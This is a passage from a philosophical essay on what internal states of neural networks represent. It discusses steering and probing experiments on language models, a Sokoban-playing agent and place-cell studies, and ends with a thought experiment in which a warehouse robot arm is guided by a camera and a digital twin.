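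The deflationary view is weaker if we take it to mean that we may ascribe any target that interests us. Nobody can explain why robot A reached a charger in the south-west by saying that G = 2 stood for the north-west, however interested they are in the north-west. Our interests can guide our choice only among things that the robot's wiring, use and history have already tied to the state, such as the image, the lamp and the corner.

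How much this leaves open depends on the system. Suppose a camera has only ever shown a trained equality network faces. Whether B2 is about expressions or the shapes of mouths may well depend on what we want explained, but it cannot be about arrows. The hand-built equality network has no camera, no task in any room and no training history. Its makers can say that it is about faces, but so far nothing else connects it to faces.

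## Which experiments could tell two isomorphic targets apart?

Williams proposes an experiment for cases where a system has a task and a history, and two structures outside it both match its internal states. The experiment is meant to find out which match the system relies on. For a language model that names capital cities, the two structures are the real pairing of countries with capitals and the pairing of names that often occur together in text.

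The experimenter reshapes the states in one layer to fit the real pairing more closely, and measures how much the model's answers improve. She then returns to the original states, fits them more closely to the word statistics, and measures the improvement again. If the model uses the real pairing as a step towards its answers, there should be a layer where fitting the real pairing improves the answers more than fitting the word statistics does. She can also loosen each fit in turn, and loosening the one the model relies on should worsen the answers more.

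Williams derives a model's task from its training, so she checks whether the answers become more probable as text for a model trained only to predict text, and whether they become more accurate for one also trained on human feedback. The two measures could lead to different conclusions about which match a model exploits.

### Only the differences count

Williams adds in a footnote that the experiment works only if the two structures don't match perfectly. He expects them to differ, because "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja".

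A short calculation shows how much depends on such cases. For each pair of items, let d be the distance between the model's states for them, w the distance that a perfect fit with the world would require, and s the distance that a perfect fit with the word statistics would require, all in the same units. We can measure each misfit by adding up the squared errors over all pairs:

E_world = Σ (d − w)²

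E_text = Σ (d − s)²

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

E_world − E_text = Σ (s − w)(2d − w − s).

A pair adds nothing to this difference if w equals s. If the two structures are exactly isomorphic, w equals s for every pair, so the two misfits are equal whatever the model's states are. Every adjustment then changes both fits by the same amount, so the experiment can't distinguish faces from arrows. The same is true for any other measure of fit that uses only the relations the isomorphism preserves.

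Two real structures usually differ somewhere, but perhaps not by much. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of parts of the world, from social relations to geography. Suppose we study 248 countries and territories, and in 220 of them the capital is also the city that text mentions most often with the country. Only the other 28 can then help us tell whether a model represents the capital or the most-mentioned city.

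The result also depends on which word statistics the experimenter chooses. "Australia" may occur most often with "Sydney", but after "The capital of Australia is", most writers continue with "Canberra". A model that learned only what follows such phrases would therefore fit the real pairing almost perfectly. If the real pairing fits a model better than plain co-occurrence counts do, the experimenter can reject those counts as an explanation, but not word statistics in general. Better statistics match the real pairing more closely, which makes it harder for the experiment to tell the two apart.

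Even a clearly higher score for the real pairing would not rule out every other candidate. An almanac that lists every country with its capital has exactly the same structure as the real pairing, so both would score the same in any such comparison.

### Adjusting language models

Williams discusses two earlier studies that come close to his experiment, both on models that are small by current standards. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested the vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". They used it in place of the usual updates in layers 18 to 23 of GPT2-Medium while the model continued a meaningless pattern, "table mug free China", repeated several times.

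This prompt has nothing to do with capitals, but the vector still raised the correct capital from about tenth to about third place, on average, in the model's ranking of possible next words. It put the correct capital first in 21.3% of cases. It had no real effect in 37% of cases, which Merullo and colleagues attribute to countries that the training text rarely mentions. For US states and their capitals, the share with no real effect was only 20%.

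To find out whether the relation this vector captures matches the world or the word counts, we would need to look separately at countries whose capital is not their most mentioned city and check, for example, whether the vector turns "Australia" into "Canberra" or "Sydney". The failures don't help us decide, because a model trained on little text about a country will probably have learned neither its capital nor which cities writers usually mention with it.

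In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that linear probes could read places and dates from the states of Llama-2 models. In the other study, *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) asked whether models use such information. They trained a probe to predict a city's latitude and longitude from a model's states, then used the probe to move a city's state step by step towards or away from the city's true coordinates. The model had to complete a sentence saying which country the city is in.

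In GPT-Neo, 80 steps towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while 80 steps away lowered it by 49.6 points, to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best performance, so a better fit could hardly help.

The large drop might have occurred because the model's state became abnormal, regardless of what the state represents. A city has only one correct location, but its state can move away from that location without limit, and after 80 steps it may be a state that no city name produces. In a related test, random noise left accuracy unchanged, which is some evidence against this explanation. But noise spreads over all directions, while the probe moves the state along a few directions that the model may use for several purposes.

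Chen and colleagues also made a comparison much like the one Williams wants. One version of their probe minimized errors in distance over the globe, and another minimized errors in the latitude and longitude values. The two kinds of error differ most clearly in the Pacific, where places just east and west of the 180-degree line are close together but have very different longitudes. They also trained a separate classifier to predict the country from the model's final states. For DeBERTa, the second model they studied, fitting the globe raised this classifier's accuracy by 2.5 points more than fitting the coordinates did. For GPT-Neo, both raised it by similar amounts.

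Both alternatives describe the same geography, so comparing them doesn't tell us whether the states are about places or words. To find out, we would need a third version that fits the states to word statistics, and probably a different question. When the question is which country a city is in, any change that groups cities by country can do well, and word statistics may group them better than a map does. Detroit and Windsor, for example, are separated only by a river but belong to different countries. Asking which of two cities is closer to a third would depend more on the map.

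An experimenter could also write the training text herself. She could invent a country, describe its map in thousands of sentences, and add stories that repeatedly mention certain distant towns together. She would then have as many pairs of towns as she needs that are far apart on the map but often mentioned together. Williams notes that neither model in the study had learned from human feedback, so on his account she should score her model's answers by how probable they are as text, not by whether they are true.

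### Staying close to natural states

Newer work offers a way to avoid the abnormal states. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the model's states over all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the seven resulting points, one per day. They drew a second curve through the model's output probabilities for the names of the days.

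Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When Wurgaft and colleagues measured straight-line distances between the states instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.53.

They also moved the state from one day to another, both along the curve and in a straight line. Along the curve, the most probable answer passed through the days in between. On the straight line, the answer often jumped, and words other than days were sometimes more probable than any single day. Averaged over the four tasks, outputs on the straight path were 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those on the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for distributions of numbers, where straight-line changes produced outputs far from the intended ones.

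Anyone who runs Williams's experiment could use such curves to check that the adjustments stay close to states the model normally produces. But moving one state along the curve doesn't change the curve's shape, so it doesn't change how well the model's states fit anything outside the model. To change that fit, the experimenter would have to reshape the curve by moving the points for all the days or months.

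The close match that Wurgaft and colleagues found is also between the model's states and its own outputs. This match would be the same if the month names referred to something else. They say they did not study where the shared geometry comes from.

Another of their experiments makes word statistics a more plausible rival explanation. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a long list of the words visited by a random walk between neighbouring points. The model's states formed a grid, and moving a state along one dimension of it changed the predicted position mostly in that dimension. These words have no such arrangement in the world, so text alone can give a model's states a shape that controls its answers. This doesn't show that the circle of months is only about words.

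They also tried a video model that predicts the next frame of Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must build momentum to climb out of a valley. Distances along the two curves again correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. This is weaker evidence than the weekday correlation, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between the same internal states. The predicted frames are better evidence, because the car moved smoothly up the hill when the researchers moved the state along the curve, while a straight path produced blurred frames and then a jump.

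### Systems that act

An experimenter can separate exactly isomorphic targets only by changing something outside the network. She can change the environment, for example by turning a smile into a frown while every arrow stays the same. She can change the task, by rewarding the network for being right about the faces even when this makes it wrong about the arrows. Or she can change the wiring, by pointing the camera at arrows. The targets are easiest to separate in systems that act, because she can see whether their actions succeed.

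*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The network has no built-in model of the game, but linear probes could read two facts about each square from its states. The first was from which direction, if any, the player would next enter the square, and the second was in which direction, if any, the player would next push a box off it.

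The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates in percent.

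| Layer | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is better evidence about a target than interchange intervention accuracy, because Bush and colleagues counted what happened on the board and not only which commands the network sent. They drew 25 levels of each kind and used rotations and reflections to make eight versions of each level, giving 200 levels of each kind. The eight versions cover all the automorphisms of a square board. But they changed only the levels, not which move each command produces. If they had also rotated the codes for the board and the moves, the same network could have solved the same puzzles with "left" and "up" exchanged, much like the two robots with different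 wiring.

The experiment still leaves two isomorphic targets, the board and the array of numbers that the network receives as input, because the array describes the whole board. Every push moves a box on the board and changes the corresponding entries in the array, so a network state that predicts one also predicts the other. To separate them, an experimenter would have to make the board and the array disagree, for example by letting a box stick while the array shows it moving, and reward the network only when the box reaches its goal on the board.

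Neuroscientists have done related experiments on place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, put mice in a virtual reality environment and identified the cells that fired at places relevant to a memory task. Activating a small number of selected cells with light was enough to bias what the mice did.

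Place cells affect behaviour, but in virtual reality a place cell might represent a position in the virtual environment, the scene on the screen, or how far the mouse has run. An experimenter can separate position from distance by making the scene move twice as fast, so that the mouse reaches each landmark after half as much running. If a cell still fires at its landmark, its firing follows the landmark rather than the distance run. The experimenter could then place the reward at either the landmark or the old running distance, and test whether the mouse's success depends on the landmark or the distance. She would need another test, such as showing the landmark from a different side, to separate the landmark's position from its image on the screen.

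*Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (Lai, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the researchers controlled part of the wiring. Their device read a rat's hippocampal activity and used it to move the rat, or an object, through a virtual arena. The rats learned to reach arbitrary goals, or bring objects to them, by producing the activity associated with the intended place.

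An experimenter with such a device could rotate its output by a quarter-turn, so that activity for the north-west corner brings the object to the north-east. The rat would miss its goals at first. If it learned to succeed again, the experimenter could turn the device off and let the rat explore the arena normally. If the same activity still occurred in the north-west, it would have kept its link to perception but acquired a different effect. On an account based on what activity indicates, it would still represent the north-west, but on one based on how the system uses the activity, there would be a reason to say it represents the north-east, at least while the device is on.

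### Two environments, one changed at a time

The following protocol applies these ideas to a network whose possible targets are exactly isomorphic. A small warehouse has four storage bays, numbered clockwise from 0 to 3, around a robot arm. A computer program keeps a virtual copy of the warehouse, called a digital twin. On each run, a crate stands in one bay of the warehouse and an icon appears in the same bay of the twin.

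The network receives two bay numbers, one from a camera above the bays and one from the twin. It computes an internal state G and sends the arm to bay G. The network gets a reward if a scale in the arm detects that the arm has lifted the crate.

1. Train twenty copies of the network from different random starting weights. Throughout training, the crate and the icon are always in matching bays.
2. Use interchange interventions to find G in each copy, then keep the alignment map fixed. At this stage, "the crate is in bay 2" and "the icon is in bay 2" fit every result equally well.
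3. Freeze the weights, move the crate to another bay, and leave the icon where it is.
4. Put the crate back, move the icon to another bay, and leave the crate where it is.
5. As a control, move both to the same new bay.
6. Let training continue with the icon always one bay clockwise from the crate.

| Change | If G follows the camera | If G follows the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Only the crate moves | G changes and the arm lifts the crate | G stays the same and the arm misses |
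| Only the icon moves | G stays the same and the arm lifts the crate | G changes and the arm misses |
| Both move together | G changes and the arm lifts the crate | G changes and the arm lifts the crate |
| Training continues with a lasting mismatch | nothing to relearn | the arm misses at first, then recovers |

Some copies may use both inputs and give mixed results, so the protocol needs more than one copy. An experimenter could also find out which input controls G without visiting the warehouse, by patching only one input, but she wouldn't learn from this which input comes from the camera.

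Suppose a technician swaps the two cables before training a second copy from the same starting weights. The inputs always agree during training, so the second copy ends with the same weights as the first, and every interchange intervention gives the same result on both. But if the first copy followed the camera, the second will follow the twin, and it will miss when only the crate moves. The warehouse experiment detects this difference, which no experiment inside the network could.

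During relearning, a copy that followed the twin can recover by changing how it computes G, so that G matches the crate's bay again. Or it can leave G matched to the icon and learn to send the arm one bay anticlockwise from it. The experimenter can tell which happened by taking the state for G = 2 from before the mismatch and inserting it into the retrained network. If the arm goes to bay 2, the network still uses G as it did before, so the change happened earlier in the processing. If the arm goes to bay 1, the change happened later.

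We need an account of content to infer a target from these results. On an account like Dretske's, G represents what it indicates. The crate and the icon were perfectly correlated during training, so the training data alone don't determine which one G indicates. Someone who holds this view must therefore consider what G does when the two differ, and will then say that G represents the crate in copies that follow the camera and the icon in copies that follow the twin.

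Shea and Williams would decide what G is about by looking at what makes the arm succeed. Training rewarded lifting crates, and in every copy in the table, with its original weights, the arm lifts the crate exactly when G matches the crate's bay. On their account, G is therefore about the crate even in copies that follow the twin. When someone moves the icon and the arm misses, G misrepresents where the crate is because the twin supplied false information.

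Suppose we train another twenty copies with a different reward, given whenever the command matches the icon's bay in the twin. As long as the crate and the icon agree, the two rewards are the same. Copies with the same starting weights and the same training runs therefore end up identical under either reward, and they make the same movements in steps 3 to 5. They differ only when training continues with the mismatch. Under the new reward, only the copies that follow the camera then have to relearn. The table shows what G represents before this last stage, according to each account.

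| G follows | Reward comes from | Target if indication decides | Target if past success decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| the camera | lifting the crate | the crate's bay | the crate's bay |
| the twin | lifting the crate | the icon's bay | the crate's bay |
| the camera | matching the icon | the crate's bay | the icon's bay |
| the twin | matching the icon | the icon's bay | the icon's bay |

The two accounts give the same target unless the input and the reward come from different environments. In that case, more runs won't settle which target is right, because both sides already accept every result. They disagree about whether a past reward can give different targets to two networks with the same weights and the same inputs.

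The same disagreement affects the choice between the crate and the camera's signal. If we project a picture of a crate onto an empty bay, a copy that follows the camera will send the arm there. This raises the same problem for an account based on indication as the mirror in robot A's room. If past success determines what G is about, and the reward came from lifting crates, then G is about the crate and is wrong on this run.
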